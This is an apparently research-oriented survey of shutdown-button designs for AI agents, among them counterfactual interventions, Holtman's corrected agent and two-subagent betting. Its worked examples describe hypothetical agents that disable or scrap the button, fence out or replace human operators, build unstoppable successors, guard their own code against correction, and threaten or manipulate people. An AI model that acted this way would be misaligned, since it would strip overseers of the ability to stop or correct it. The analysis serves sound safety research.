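Here q plays the same role as 1 − w in Carey's formula. The agent gives no weight to the other 999,998 cases in a million, although people will almost certainly face one of those. It has no reason to push the button or to stop anyone else from pushing it, because pushing makes no difference in the two cases it gives weight to.

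The roll imitates an intervention because it is independent of everything else in the factory. When the button is stuck, people are as likely to be alarmed, and the machine is as likely to be broken, as at any other time. Conditioning on the first mechanism being active therefore does not change those probabilities.

The agent still obeys a real press. If it sees the button down, either someone pushed it or the second mechanism did. Only the second possibility carries any utility, so the agent follows the shutdown goal. If the button is up, it follows the normal goal for a similar reason. Before the button's position is settled, the agent gathers resources useful in either case and puts off important decisions until it knows which goal to pursue.

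This depends on the die staying hidden and out of the agent's control. An agent that learned that neither mechanism was active would get a utility of 0 from every plan, so it would have no reason to prefer one over another. An agent that could influence the roll could bring back the improbability drive, as Fallenstein showed for Armstrong's random event.

Another design, the "probabilistic off-switch", hides the result behind a calculation that isn't worth doing:

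1. A program draws a random whole number x between 0 and 10^100. The off-switch is defective only if x is 0.
2. The program scrambles x into another number, y. A powerful computer needs a tenth of a second to get back from y to x.
3. The program erases x and gives y to both the off-switch and the agent.
4. When someone presses the switch, a computer inside it recovers x. If x is 0, nothing happens. Otherwise the switch shuts the agent down.

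The agent receives its normal utility only if x is 0. Otherwise it gets at most a tiny amount, α, which shrinks with every action it takes. It could calculate x itself, but if α is small enough, knowing the answer isn't worth even a tenth of a second's delay. Suppose the delay would lower its utility by 0.001 if x is 0. The probability that x is 0 is about 10^−100, so the expected loss is about 10^−103, and the agent will skip the calculation only if α is smaller than that. The agent then works as if the switch were defective, although the switch almost certainly isn't. If the designers make α too large, the agent does the calculation, finds that x isn't 0 and stops acting. They can then lower α and try again.

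The design works only if a defective switch can't be repaired and no hardware fault could make it stop the agent anyway. Otherwise, the agent would spend resources on destroying the switch. Armstrong also pointed out that the agent could build a subagent to pursue the normal goal and then shut itself down. If building the subagent took a single action, the agent would still get half of α when x wasn't 0, and the subagent would carry on with the work in case x was 0. The switch's designer changed the utility function to deal with several such objections, but later added a note saying that the post no longer deserved attention.

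### Two subagents that bet on the button

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, use two interventions but give each to a separate part of the AI. In their basic model the AI acts, people press the button or leave it alone, and the AI acts again. The proposal works like this:

1. The AI contains two subagents. One pursues the normal goal and plans under do(no press). The other pursues the shutdown goal and plans under do(press).
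2. Both have to agree on each action. If either uses its veto, the AI takes a default action chosen by the designers.
3. Before the button's state is settled, the subagents can make binding agreements. The first is sure that nobody will press, so it happily promises the second full control after a press. The second is sure that somebody will press, so it promises the first full control if nobody does.
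4. Once the button's state is known, one subagent wins the bet and takes over.

Suppose each subagent values full control at 100 and shared control at 50. Each plans as if it is certain to win the bet, so each expects the bet to raise its score by 50. The AI therefore follows the shutdown goal after a press and the normal goal otherwise, without anyone having to calculate compensation for the difference between the two.

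The vetoes are meant to keep shutdown possible in the meantime. If the first subagent proposes building a machine that will run the factory forever and ignore the button, the second vetoes the plan because it expects the result to be worse than the default under the shutdown goal. More generally, the AI's first action has to be at least as good as the default by both goals.

This makes the default action important. If the default is to do nothing, which seems the safest choice, a subagent that wants to shut down may prefer it to every other action and veto them all. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the default is not the best outcome for either subagent. A commenter described a related problem with investments. Suppose the default action gives 0 at every step, while investing gives −1 at the first step and 10 at every step afterwards. The second subagent is sure that shutdown will come before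 the first return, so it expects only the loss of 1 and vetoes the investment. The reply was that the shutdown goal needn't count this loss at all. That is true, but the designers must still write a shutdown goal that permits useful investments and forbids machines that can't be stopped.

The subagents may also bargain badly. Another commenter pointed out that either subagent could threaten to veto everything unless it got a larger share of control. Yet another pointed out that each had a motive to destroy the other before the button's state was settled. The proposal assumes that the AI's internal rules prevent the subagents from acting outside the negotiation.

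Wentworth and Lorell were least confident that neither subagent would try to manipulate the button. One commenter challenged this claim with a paperclip lottery that someone else has entered the AI into. If the AI wins, it gets a large number of paperclips and becomes harder to shut down. The commenter then reduced the problem to three equally likely scenarios:

- A: people press the button, and both subagents score 0.
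- B: people leave the button alone, and both subagents score 0.
- C: the AI gets control of the button. The first subagent scores 6 and the second scores −6.

The only choice is whether the AI presses the button in scenario C. If it does, the first subagent counts only B and expects 0, while the second counts A and C and expects (0 − 6) / 2 = −3. If it doesn't, the first subagent counts B and C and expects (0 + 6) / 2 = 3, while the second counts only A and expects 0. Both subagents expect 3 more if the AI doesn't press the button in C, so they agree to control the button.

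Defenders of the proposal replied that this calculation conditions on the button's state, whereas the proposal intervenes on it. Under do(no press), the first subagent counts all three scenarios and supposes that the button stays up in each, so it expects (0 + 0 + 6) / 3 = 2 whatever the AI plans to do in C. The second subagent expects −2 either way.

| What the AI does in scenario C | First subagent, conditioning | Second subagent, conditioning | First subagent, intervening | Second subagent, intervening |
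|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 0 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Leave it alone | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The commenter agreed that this answered the calculation, though not a separate worry that the AI would keep people away from the button.

To allow for a press at any time, Wentworth and Lorell add one subagent for each moment when the button could first be pressed, plus one for the case where it never is. They suggest extending this to other instructions by having a subagent for every possible sequence of them. With only two possible instructions at each of 20 moments, the AI would need more than a million subagents, each with a veto. One commenter worried that at least one of so many subagents would always object. Another replied that subagents for neighbouring moments would want nearly the same things. That seems plausible for a shutdown button but less so for long lists of unrelated instructions.

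### Ignoring a hand that moves towards the button

Interventions remove the link between the button and the rest of the world from the agent's planning, so the agent can't exploit it. But people use that link all the time. Someone who sees an alarmed manager run towards the button expects a press and prepares for it. An agent with fixed weights can see the manager and infer that something has gone wrong in the factory, but it doesn't change how much it prepares for a press.

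Suppose the factory agent is moving a heavy load with a crane. Setting the load down early lowers the normal score by 5, and leaving it in the air when someone presses the button lowers the shutdown score by 20. If the agent gives a press a weight of 0.1, it calculates an expected loss of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for setting the load down and 0.1 × 20 = 2 for leaving it up, so it keeps the load in the air. When the manager's hand is on the button and the real chance of a press is 99%, the expected losses should be 0.05 and 19.8, but the agent still uses 4.5 and 2. Raising the weight to 0.25 would make the agent set the load down in this case, but it would also set it down when the building was empty.

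Setting the weights to the real chance of a press doesn't solve this, because the agent uses the average chance across all situations. In another small example, the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip, then makes a paperclip or a staple. Afterwards, people press the button only if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if they press, a staple is worth 2 if they don't, and each is worth nothing otherwise. Making a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails would be worth 2.5 on average. But the agent gives each button state a weight of one half even after seeing the coin, so it values a paperclip at 1.5 and a staple at 1. It therefore always makes paperclips, which is worth only 1.5 on average.

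Ideally, an agent that saw people preparing to stop it would suspect that its goal was wrong and start a safe shutdown before doing any more damage. Under all of these formulas, the agent instead reacts only when the button is pressed, which may be too late for a shutdown to help.

According to Arbital, researchers suspected a more general kind of misbehaviour, because the agent may give the actual world a probability close to zero. Suppose that on ten occasions it has seen the button move exactly as people's hands did. If it treats the button as a fair coin unconnected to those hands, that record has a probability of 1 in 1,024. A longer record would be even less likely, and it is hard to say how an agent should plan in a world it considers almost impossible.

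### Losing bets

Taylor listed two problems with the button that occasionally fails, and the first is bad bets. The agent cares only about cases in which a hidden mechanism controls the button. It therefore acts as if the button's position were uncorrelated with people's intention to press it, or with the force they apply to it. If another agent with more conventional beliefs offers it a bet that makes sense only on that assumption, it will accept. (Her second problem concerns what people would do after the button failed to go down.)

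In an example from Carey, a press switches an agent from making chairs to making tables, and money is equally useful for both. A human puts a finger on the button, after which a press follows 99% of the time. Someone then offers the agent a coupon that pays $1 if the button stays up. The coupon is worth about 1 cent, but an agent that gives the two button states equal weight will pay up to 50 cents for it. A seller who charges 40 cents makes an average profit of 39 cents per coupon. When nobody is near the button, the seller can also profit from the opposite coupon, which pays $1 after a press. By repeating these trades often enough, the seller could take everything the agent has.

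Taylor raised the same problem with the two subagents. One possible fix is to add a third subagent that uses the AI's ordinary beliefs and cares only about making money from the other two. Its bets should pull the AI's overall odds back towards the real odds, but nobody in that discussion knew whether adding it would also bring back the incentive to influence the button.

Like Armstrong's agent, this agent can suffer these losses without holding a false belief. Any such loss is a failure to someone who wants the shutdown button to leave the agent's other abilities intact, but it may be acceptable to someone who mainly wants to be able to stop the agent, depending on how many such bets other people can find.

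### Letting the agent learn from the hand

Carey tries to stop the agent from making the losing bets by having it intervene on people's behaviour and the button together. The agent considers each combination, such as "finger on the button, button down", and weights it by its real probability under some reference policy that the agent isn't currently optimising. Once it sees the finger on the button, it gives 99 times as much weight to a press as to no press. It values the first coupon at about 1 cent, and in the crane example it would set the load down. It still can't gain by influencing the finger, because the intervention fixes the finger's position too.

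But the agent now relies on its own estimate of whether people will press. If a faulty model leaves the agent certain that they won't, it stops preparing for a press and may resist shutdown. Carey calls this a fatal objection, because people want a shutdown button precisely for cases where the agent is malfunctioning.

Carey's next version mixes the two approaches. A fixed share of the weight goes to a press, whatever the agent has observed, and the rest follows the agent's estimates. With a fixed share of 5%, an agent that rightly expects no press would still pay about 5 cents for a worthless coupon that pays out after one. That is much less than 50 cents, but Carey doubts that anyone can remove the loss entirely. An agent that always gives some weight to a press will sometimes give it too much, and an agent that lets the weight fall to zero with its estimates faces the fatal objection again.

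How much the remaining bets matter depends on what the agent is supposed to do after a press. If shutting down takes few resources and the agent already has them, it has little reason to give up output to have more resources for shutdown. In a volatile environment, where keeping the button working could take a great deal of resources, even a small fixed share might divert a lot of effort.

The repaired agent also values information about the things it intervenes on, because the button's state determines which goal it should pursue. Carey warns that if looking at the button left the agent slightly unsure whether the button was up or down, the agent might take the human apart to find out.

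## Whether such an agent would guard the button, neglect it or lock it away

An agent that assumes that nothing can cause the button to be pressed gains nothing by cutting the wire or frightening people away. But the button is also a physical object in the factory that takes up space, contains a little copper and slowly corrodes. How the agent treats it depends on where the designers place the intervention.

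A button press takes effect through a chain of events: people become alarmed, somebody walks through a door to the button, a finger closes a contact, a wire carries the signal, and the agent's program reads it and stops. If the designers apply do() to the contact, the agent assumes that the contact stays open or closed whatever happens to the people, the door and the finger. The wire and the program come later in the chain, so their condition still affects what the agent expects.

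### A button that nobody will ever press

An agent that plans only under do(no press) wouldn't replace a corroded contact in the button, because the repair would reduce its output from 100 units to 99. If the copper is worth half a unit as scrap, the agent would dismantle the button, because that would raise its output to 100.5. It would do this without aiming to stop people from using the button, much as a builder might remove a fire alarm from a building that couldn't burn.

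Adding a second score for the shutdown goal helps with only part of the path. Under do(press), the agent supposes that the contact closes even if it has rusted solid, so repairing it still doesn't raise the agent's score. Replacing the wire can raise the shutdown score, however. Suppose that score has a weight of 0.25, and the old wire has a 10% chance of failing, which would lower the score by 50. Installing a new wire or a new contact would reduce output by 1 unit each.

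- New wire: 0.25 × 0.1 × 50 − 0.75 × 1 = +0.5
- New contact: 0 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.75

The agent replaces the wire and leaves the contact alone. Somebody could then press a dead button attached to a wire in excellent condition.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their design, in which two subagents bet on whether the button will be pressed, doesn't try to make the AI maintain the button or look after the people who operate it. The AI wouldn't particularly care if its work killed them as a side effect. A commenter asked whether the subagent with the shutdown goal would veto removing the button. It wouldn't, because it expects the button to be pressed either way. The hope is that the other subagent won't bother to remove a button it expects to stay unpressed.

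That hope depends on how much the agent would give up by removing the button. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, where Olah and Taylor's idea first appeared, assumes in its toy games that destroying the button means making one fewer paperclip. A real button might be in the way of a new machine, and then the agent could gain by removing it.

Neglect would damage an undo button more than a shutdown switch, because undoing requires a record of how things stood before. An agent that plans under do(no press) assumes the button will never be pressed, so it erases backups to free the storage for something useful. It also has no reason to use bolts instead of glue when glue is quicker, because it assumes nobody will ever ask it to take anything apart.

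The second score can help here, provided the designers write the shutdown goal so that it values restoring things. Suppose keeping backups reduces output by 3 units and raises the score after an undo command by 20. With a weight of 0.25 on that score and 0.75 on output, the agent compares a gain of 5 with a loss of 2.25 and keeps the backups. With weights of 0.05 and 0.95, it compares a gain of 1 with a loss of 2.85 and erases them. If the weight follows the real chance that people will press the button, the agent keeps the fewest backups when people trust it most, and they may not find out until they ask it to undo something.

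### What Holtman's agent does for a tenth of a car

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020; first version 2019), Holtman simulated a related agent that runs a car factory. At each step the agent can build ten cars, either petrol or electric. A petrol car is worth 2 until people press a button and −2 afterwards, while an electric car is always worth 1. Left to themselves, people press the button after the sixth step. An uncorrected agent gives up some production to lobby people to press it later.

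The corrected agent receives compensation when people press the button, as in the 2015 design, but its program calculates the amount from the state of the factory at that moment. The agent therefore gains nothing by arranging a press after a breakdown. Until the press, it works as if nobody will press the button, although it can calculate exactly when people will. In one run, it stops production in the sixth step to build a better petrol line, which it never uses.

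Holtman then gave the agent two extra options in the third step. It could press the button itself, or disable it completely. Either option multiplied that step's output by a factor, which Holtman varied from run to run:

- At 0.98 and 0.99, the agent did neither, and people pressed the button after the sixth step as usual.
- At exactly 1, it was indifferent between pressing the button, disabling it and leaving it alone.
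- At 1.01 and 1.02, it always pressed or disabled the button, with no preference between the two.

The agent would disable the button and keep making petrol cars until the end of the run in exchange for one per cent of a step's output, which is a tenth of a car.

The 2015 design left the same gap. Holtman proposes making sure that interfering with the button always uses up resources, which he expects to be fairly easy. In his example, a program inside the agent checks for regular permission messages, signed with a secret key, from a remote centre. If the messages stop, the program treats this as a press of the button. To disable this button, the agent would have to crack the encryption or steal the key, and either would use a lot of resources.

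This arrangement also makes neglect less dangerous, because the agent stops if the message line to the centre fails. With an ordinary button, the agent keeps working after the button corrodes, and nobody notices. The agent still has no reason to maintain the message line, however.

The agent does guard one part of the mechanism, the code that tells it how to respond to a press. It judges future actions by its present reward function, so it usually has reason to prevent changes that would make it act differently later. Holtman tested how strongly it resists such changes with a creature called the Bribal Cat, which offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes its correction term. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, then starts lobbying. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, it refuses 5,004 cars and accepts 5,006. Holtman warns against making the penalty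 too large, because the agent might then divert a lot of resources to protecting its code from giant meteorites.

The agent takes no such care of equipment that only matters after the button is pressed. In another run, the electric production line will be wrecked at the tenth step unless the agent gives up one petrol car. The corrected agent keeps the car. After the press, it builds electric cars for three steps and then builds nothing.

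Holtman fixes this by adding another penalty of 10,000 that applies whenever the agent could no longer score at least 5 on the shutdown goal. The agent then gives up the car and saves the line. Soares and colleagues had listed five demands, and Holtman uses this case to add a sixth, that the agent should maintain the sensors and equipment that a minimally successful shutdown will need. Designers could protect backups in the same way, but the agent would have reason to keep only enough of them to stay above the threshold.

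### Successors that don't listen

An agent can also leave the button working and move the work elsewhere. In Holtman's simulation, the agent can build a second petrol line run by a separate program. One version of the program stops when the main agent tells it to, and the other can't be stopped. Both versions cost the same, and the corrected agent is indifferent between them. Adding the penalty that protects the shutdown goal makes the agent build the version that stops.

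Wentworth doubted this result. In a discussion of the two-subagent proposal, he argued that before anyone presses the button, the agent plans as if it will pursue its normal goal forever, so it should prefer successors that do the same. A defender of Holtman pointed to the simulations and offered to program any counterexample. Wentworth gave one in which the agent builds one of two machines at the start and makes no further choices. The first makes a petrol car at every step whatever happens, while the second makes petrol cars until people press the button, then switches to electric ones. Wentworth expected the agent to prefer the first machine and thought, less confidently, that it would do so even with the extra penalty.

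Both seem to be right about their own examples. In a ten-step run with a press after the fourth step, and without the discount that Holtman applies to later rewards, the compensation at the press equals whatever the normal goal could still have earned from that point. The normal goal earns 10 × 2 = 20 with the machine that ignores the button, and 4 × 2 + 6 × 1 = 14 with the machine that switches when the button is down. The agent therefore prefers the machine that ignores the button.

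In Holtman's simulation, the second line takes its orders from the main agent instead of watching the button. The compensation is calculated as if the main agent keeps its normal goal and so never gives the order to stop. The two versions therefore earn the same, which explains the indifference. The extra penalty should also change the result in Wentworth's example, since a machine that goes on making petrol cars after the press scores negatively on the shutdown goal for the rest of the run.

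An agent that applies do(no press) to the button itself would be indifferent in Wentworth's example too, because it assumes neither machine will ever receive a button press. But a machine needs a receiver to respond to a button, and the agent can save a little by leaving the receiver out.

The penalty also covers only what the shutdown goal measures. In the car factory, that goal counts finished cars, so an unstoppable program that makes petrol engines incurs no penalty. Holtman expects that agents will usually keep control of their helpers anyway, because the agents' plans may change. He also suggests that society could make components with built-in stop functions cheaper than those without. A direct penalty for unstoppable helpers would need a definition of "helper", which is hard to settle. If the agent subsidises a hobby club whose members enjoy building petrol engines, it can stop the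 subsidy after someone presses the button, but it's unclear whether it should also disband the club.

Copying seems to avoid the problem of successors that resist shutdown, because a copy of an agent that obeys the button should obey it too. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes agents that ignore how likely they are to run for a short or a long time. One participant in a discussion of such agents was optimistic because they could copy themselves perfectly just by copying their parameters. To make a capable successor that resisted shutdown, they would probably have to train one, which people could watch for more easily, and they wouldn't go to extra trouble to hide this. The participant conceded, however, that it is hard to ensure that agents always prefer successors people can shut down.

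A commenter on the two-subagent proposal described how a copy of the AI could escape the button. If the designers apply the intervention to the signal that reaches the AI rather than to the button, both subagents are sure that the signal will arrive as they expect, so when the AI copies itself they leave out the equipment that carries it. Wentworth replied that the AI should be free to copy itself as long as the copy also respects the signal. But even a copy that respects the signal can keep working after a press if nothing carries the signal to it.

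### A vault with no people in it

The two subagents have a strong interest in how the AI reads the button, because each has bet its share of control on the result. A commenter argued that they would therefore put the button in a high-security vault, surround it with sensors and keep people out. People could cut the wires or stand between the button and the camera, and the subagents see no benefit in having them there.

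Suppose each subagent values full control at 100 and losing the bet at 0. With people near the button, there is a 2% chance that somebody disturbs the reading and control goes to the wrong subagent, so each subagent expects 98. If a vault removes this risk but lowers each subagent's payoff by 1, each expects 99, so both agree to build it.

The vault would also shut out somebody who had come to press the button for a good reason. Neither subagent counts this as a loss, because the first is sure that the button will stay up whoever comes near it, and the second is sure that it will go down even with nobody in the room. A veto protects people only from plans that at least one subagent dislikes, so it does not protect them from the vault, which both subagents like.

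Wentworth addressed a related worry, that the subagents might tamper with the button's signal. He replied that they would change it only to make it more accurate, since each expects the button to end up in its favour and so stands to lose from a misreading. This is a good answer about tampering, but it doesn't answer the objection about access, because the vault's purpose is to make the reading more accurate. The signal would correctly read "not pressed" for as long as the vault kept people from reaching the button.

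The subagents might not build the vault if they would lose a lot by building it or if the risk of a misreading were small. With a risk of 0.1% and the same loss from building, each would expect 99.9 without the vault and about 99 with it. Designers could therefore weaken the motive to build it by making the sensor hard to disturb. This would work only while the subagents expected to lose more by adding a door than from misreadings, and the AI would have no reason to open a door that was already shut.

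### Guarding the circuitry from people

Designers could tell an agent not to neglect its button, but they would have to decide exactly what it should protect. Armstrong (2017) points out in *Corrigibility thoughts II* that designers usually define a correction as a narrow physical event, such as a button press or a charge in a wire, and leave the person who decides when to press out of the definition. An AI might therefore replace the operator with a robot that presses a button, or with a second wire.

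The AI is indifferent between a human operator and a robot that would press the button on exactly the same occasions. It could be deterred from replacing the human if doing so takes some effort, or if the human may know things it wants to learn. But it could also find it quicker to have a robot read that information from the operator's brain. Armstrong's most awkward case is an AI that is reasonably keen to preserve the system for correcting it. Such an AI might consider a robot operator the prudent choice because people die.

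Under the post, a commenter asked what was wrong with motivating the AI to maintain the shutdown circuitry. The reply was that the AI would have a reason to kill the human, to prevent any tampering. If the design required somebody to press a button, a machine could press it afterwards. An order to protect the circuitry doesn't protect the human part of the system unless the designers define that part too.

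A larger penalty makes the agent more careful about corrosion, but also more motivated to keep visitors away. Suppose an agent loses 10,000 if the circuitry breaks, and each visit by a technician has a one in a thousand chance of breaking it. Each visit then carries an expected loss of 10, and the agent will accept any loss up to that to prevent it. One of Holtman's suggested safeguards has a similar effect, because it penalizes the agent whenever any object enters a "safety zone" around its core and the hardware that receives its messages. People count as objects, so the agent has reason to fence the zone off. In his design they could still stop it from the remote centre, as long as the agent left the centre alone.

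Armstrong suggests defining the operator properly, securing the operator both physically and mentally, or hoping that the AI learns early on not to harm people. Another commenter proposed avoiding the definition by having the AI defer to whatever controls its input channel, much as a sail moves a boat with the wind although nobody has measured the wind. The objection was that an AI able to control the operator would then become its own operator. The commenter answered that an AI doing what its present operator wants won't take over, because the operator doesn't want it to. A third participant noted that the operator's spouse, the director of the film the operator saw last night, and a dolphin in the film also influence the input channel.

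### Rewarding the agent when attempts to press succeed

*Stop button* (2021), a proposal on the forum LessWrong, moves the intervention further back along the path, from the button to the person. The agent considers two imagined cases, one in which somebody tries to press the button and one in which nobody does. Its utility is:

U = B_s + V_f

B_s is high if, when somebody tries to press the button, it goes down and the agent stops. V_f is the normal goal's score when nobody tries. The agent assumes it can't influence whether people try, so it has no reason to frighten or flatter them. But everything between the attempt and the shutdown now affects its utility, including the door, the contact and the wire.

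Suppose a successful stop is worth 200 and a full factory run is worth 98, which allows for the few accidental knocks that stop the factory. People who try to press the button succeed 95% of the time.

- Leave the button open: 0.95 × 200 + 98 = 288
- Lock it away, which prevents the knocks: 0 + 100 = 100
- Spend 1 on a clearer path to the button, which raises the success rate to 99%: 0.99 × 200 + 97 = 295

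The agent clears the path because, unlike the subagents with their vault, it loses a great deal by keeping people out. This result depends on the value of a successful stop. If a stop were worth only 1, the agent would lock the button away, because doing so would give 100 and leaving it open would give 98.95. In discussion, the proposal's author accepted that designers would have to balance the two terms.

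The author works through many scenarios. In one, people are so pleased with the agent that they want to destroy the button, and the agent does best by persuading them to keep it. In another, hostile aliens try to press the button. The agent keeps them away, watches for any human who wants to press it, and presses it on that person's behalf. The design is unusual in giving the agent a reason to keep out vandals while still letting people stop it.

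Some of the side effects are undesirable. A person might trip and die on the way to the button, so the agent has a reason to monitor everyone closely for signs of wanting to press it. The agent also has a reason to keep people alive, possibly in conditions worse than death, because dead people can't try to press the button. It has no reason to connect its other machines to the button. In one scenario, the agent stops when told to, but its drones go on to kill everyone, and both terms are still high.

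Soares objected that the agent might not recognize a real shutdown attempt as the kind its utility function refers to. In his example, the agent is setting up machinery to kill everyone because its normal goal happens to call for that. People see this and want to shut it down, so the agent locks the doors and puts heavy shielding around the button. It reasons that these people want to press the button because of what they have seen, whereas its utility function refers to people whose wish to press it has been set by an outside intervention.

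According to the author, training would prevent this. The agent would practise in simulations where it carried out its current plans, including any that gave people cause to object. At some point the simulation would make people try to stop the agent, and training would reward it for letting them. An agent that had built a lockable lair would learn not to lock it. If people already wanted to stop the agent, making them want to would change nothing, so a real attempt and an imagined one should look the same to the agent.

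Soares doubted that a highly capable agent would generalise in this way. Nothing the agent did in training would affect people's wish to stop it, but its behaviour in the real world plainly would, and the agent would notice that it was in a situation unlike any it had trained for. The author later admitted having underestimated this problem, though an agent that shuts down soon after people try to stop it would have little time to go wrong.

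After several revisions, Soares restated the idea in a form he thought made some progress. The agent is certain that people's wish to stop it follows a course it can't affect, and it treats a button press as evidence of that wish. He compared this with a design his colleagues already knew, in which the agent obeys the button without treating it as evidence of anything. The new version gives the agent "an incentive to keep the button around", but it requires a belief that is further from the truth and easier to break. Anyone could win money from the agent by betting that people will want to stop it as soon as it does something frightening.

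Another approach is to require that a design keep people in control. Carey and Everitt define a condition called shutdown instructability and prove that it is enough for people to keep their autonomy and avoid harm. The table compares the designs by the three meanings of "protect".

| Design | Does it stop people pressing? | Does it keep the button working? | Does it keep people away? |
|---|---|---|---|
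| Plans only under do(no press) | Only if blocking brings some other gain | No, and it may use the button for scrap | Has no reason to, but no reason to let them in |
| Holtman's corrected agent | Yes, if disabling the button adds even 1% to one step's output | Guards its own code; needs a penalty to preserve equipment for after a press | Yes, if designers add the safety zone |
| Two subagents that bet on the button | Not as an aim | Maintains the sensor and wire, but not the contact | Yes, if a vault costs less than the risk of a misreading |
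| Agent with orders to protect the circuitry | Yes, as a side effect | Yes | Yes, and it may replace the operator |
| *Stop button* | No, if a successful stop is worth enough | Yes, but it may build machines without one | No, but it watches them closely |
| Any design that meets Carey and Everitt's condition | No, where people need to press | Well enough for people to stop it | No, where that would cost them control |

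## Why defences against other interference keep people from the button

An agent that assumes nothing can press its button has no reason to keep people away, as long as the button is the only thing they could use against it. But people can also cut the power, smash the machines or stop delivering materials. Taylor's second problem with the button that occasionally fails, which she credits to Yudkowsky, starts from what people do when they push a button and nothing happens.

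Her agent plans partly for the rare case in which a hidden mechanism holds the button up. The argument goes like this:

1. In some of those cases, people become alarmed and push the button, and it doesn't move.
2. They still want to stop the agent, so they try something else. Taylor's example is bombs.
3. Bombs lower the agent's score on its normal goal, which is the score it is trying to raise in exactly these cases.
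4. The agent therefore prefers plans that keep people from using bombs after the button has failed. Taylor suggests that it might manipulate them psychologically.

The agent doesn't need any interest in the button itself to make these preparations. But because it can't tell whether the mechanism is active, it also makes them in the real factory, where the button almost certainly works. Taylor attributes both this problem and the losing bets to the agent ignoring nearly all of the probability. The agent plans for cases in which alarmed people routinely stand next to an unpressed button, although this is rare in a real factory.

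Armstrong's detonator has the same weakness. An observer who pressed it and heard no explosion would look for another way to destroy the AI, and the AI plans for that situation. The probabilistic off-switch, which hides its state behind a calculation, requires that the programmers have no way to terminate the agent or interfere with its plan except by pressing the switch. Otherwise, an agent that assumes the switch is defective might try to deceive or neutralise them.

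The people who own the building and pay for an agent's electricity could cut its power. In the discussion under *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a commenter asked whether the easiest way to test ideas about shutdown would be to turn off the power to the cloud servers that run a model. Most people would eventually think of this, and a capable agent would expect them to.

### A fence, with and without a gate

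Suppose that people in the factory become alarmed with probability 0.4, as before, and that a full run is worth 100 units. If the button did nothing, three quarters of the alarmed people would cut the power, reducing the output to 0, and the rest would give up. Under do(no press), the agent expects a power cut with probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. It can fence the whole site for 5 units.

- No fence: 0.7 × 100 = 70
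- Fence: 100 − 5 = 95

The agent builds the fence, and would give up as much as 30 points of its score to do so. The fence also encloses the button, so alarmed people, who used to reach it every time, now never do. This doesn't change the agent's score, because under do(no press) the button stays up whether or not anyone can reach it.

A considerate builder would add a gate that led only to the button. If building the fence with a gate lowers the agent's payoff by 6, to 94, the agent builds the plain fence because that gives it a higher payoff. If the button happens to stand beside an existing doorway, and leaving a gap there reduces the loss to 4, the agent builds the fence with the gate.

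| Plan | Value to the agent | Can alarmed people reach the button? |
|---|---|---|
| No fence | 70 | Yes |
| Plain fence, costing 5 | 95 | No |
| Fence with a gate, costing 6 | 94 | Yes |
| Fence with a gate, costing 4 | 96 | Yes |

So a difference of one unit in building costs decides whether people keep their button, and a hundredth of a unit would be enough. The agent gives their access no weight at all. If it gave access even a small weight, a large enough danger to people would justify a gate.

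A gate can also be a weak point. Suppose one in ten of the people who would cut the power can find their way from the gate to the cable. The chance of a power cut is then 0.03, and the fence with the cheaper gate is worth 97 − 4 = 93. The agent goes back to the plain fence, even though it costs more to build.

Adding a second score for the shutdown goal doesn't help much. Under do(press), the button goes down by itself, so access is worthless there as well. The fence lowers the second score only if fences count as harmful under the shutdown goal. If that score has a weight of 0.25, the fence adds 0.75 × 25 = 18.75 through the normal goal, so the shutdown score would have to fall by more than 75 to prevent the fence. Wentworth and Lorell's second subagent could veto the fence over a much smaller loss, but, as with the vault, it may see no loss. One commenter worried that both subagents might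 easily prefer to kill people quickly, even if those people had no effect on the button.

Holtman's remedy is to make pressing or disabling the button take a lot of resources, which works on an agent that gains nothing from interfering. But the fence gives the agent a net gain of 25 units, and the agent builds it without touching the button, so a stronger lock or better encryption wouldn't change that gain.

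Penalizing the agent for holding people back has a different problem, which is that the interference must be detected. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, imagines a video system that detects when one of the agent's robots restrains a person walking towards the controls. He thinks such a penalty could sometimes add a layer of safety, but nobody can build a sensor that detects unwanted manipulation in general. In the factory example, the video would show a fence with nobody near it, so the system would not penalize the agent.

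The fence is also nearly useless against the danger it is meant for, because people who have a working button don't need to cut the power. If the hidden mechanism holds the button up one time in a million, the real chance of a power cut is 0.3 in a million, so the agent has given up 5 units to prevent an average loss of 0.00003 units. But once the fence is up, alarmed people can't reach the button, so they look for the power cable, which the fence also protects.

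### Closing the gate in time

Suppose instead that the agent can put up a barrier instantly, for the same 5 units, when it needs one. It could then wait until people have pushed the button, seen it fail and turned towards the power cable. That happens in 30% of the cases it plans for, so waiting is worth 100 − 0.3 × 5 = 98.5, which is better than the permanent fence.

Waiting is also harmless in practice. When real people press the real button, the agent starts to shut down before it has built anything.

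Unfortunately, this depends on the agent being confident it can act quickly enough. If people would reach the cable first one time in ten, the expected value of waiting falls by another 0.3 × 0.1 × 100 = 3, to 95.5. Putting up the barrier at the first sign of alarm is worth 100 − 0.4 × 5 = 98. The agent therefore shuts people out as soon as the manager looks worried, which is when they need the button. If the barrier takes a month to build, only the fence built in advance will work.

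*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes another case in which an agent could race people to its stop button. The agent plans in an imagined world where pressing the button doesn't stop it, then takes the same action in the real world. It therefore has no direct incentive to prevent a press. However, it might consider threatening to kill everyone unless they help it make paperclips, and it predicts that people are more likely to give in if it first blocks their access to the button. This is because the people in the imagined world resemble real people, who would hope to use the button, even though pressing it there does nothing.

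Holtman advises that overseers, human or automatic, watch for this move and press the button before the agent can block it. If the agent predicts that they will always press it in time, it has no incentive to try. A separate safety device stops the agent when its expected score exceeds a set limit, which might stop a very promising plan for coercion before the agent takes the first step. A plan that has a good chance of success but stays under the limit would get past both safeguards.

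### The attack that never happens

In a simulation in Holtman's 2020 paper, the agent prepares for an attack that happens only in its calculations. The setting is again the car factory, but people now switch the agent from petrol to electric cars by uploading a new goal at an input terminal. The agent's compensation for the change depends on an imagined future in which the upload has no effect and the agent keeps making petrol cars.

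In the second version of the simulation, the people in that imagined future react. They notice that the agent is still making the wrong cars and that using the terminal again doesn't help, so they conclude that something is broken. After about three steps, they attack the factory and permanently disable the equipment for making petrol cars.

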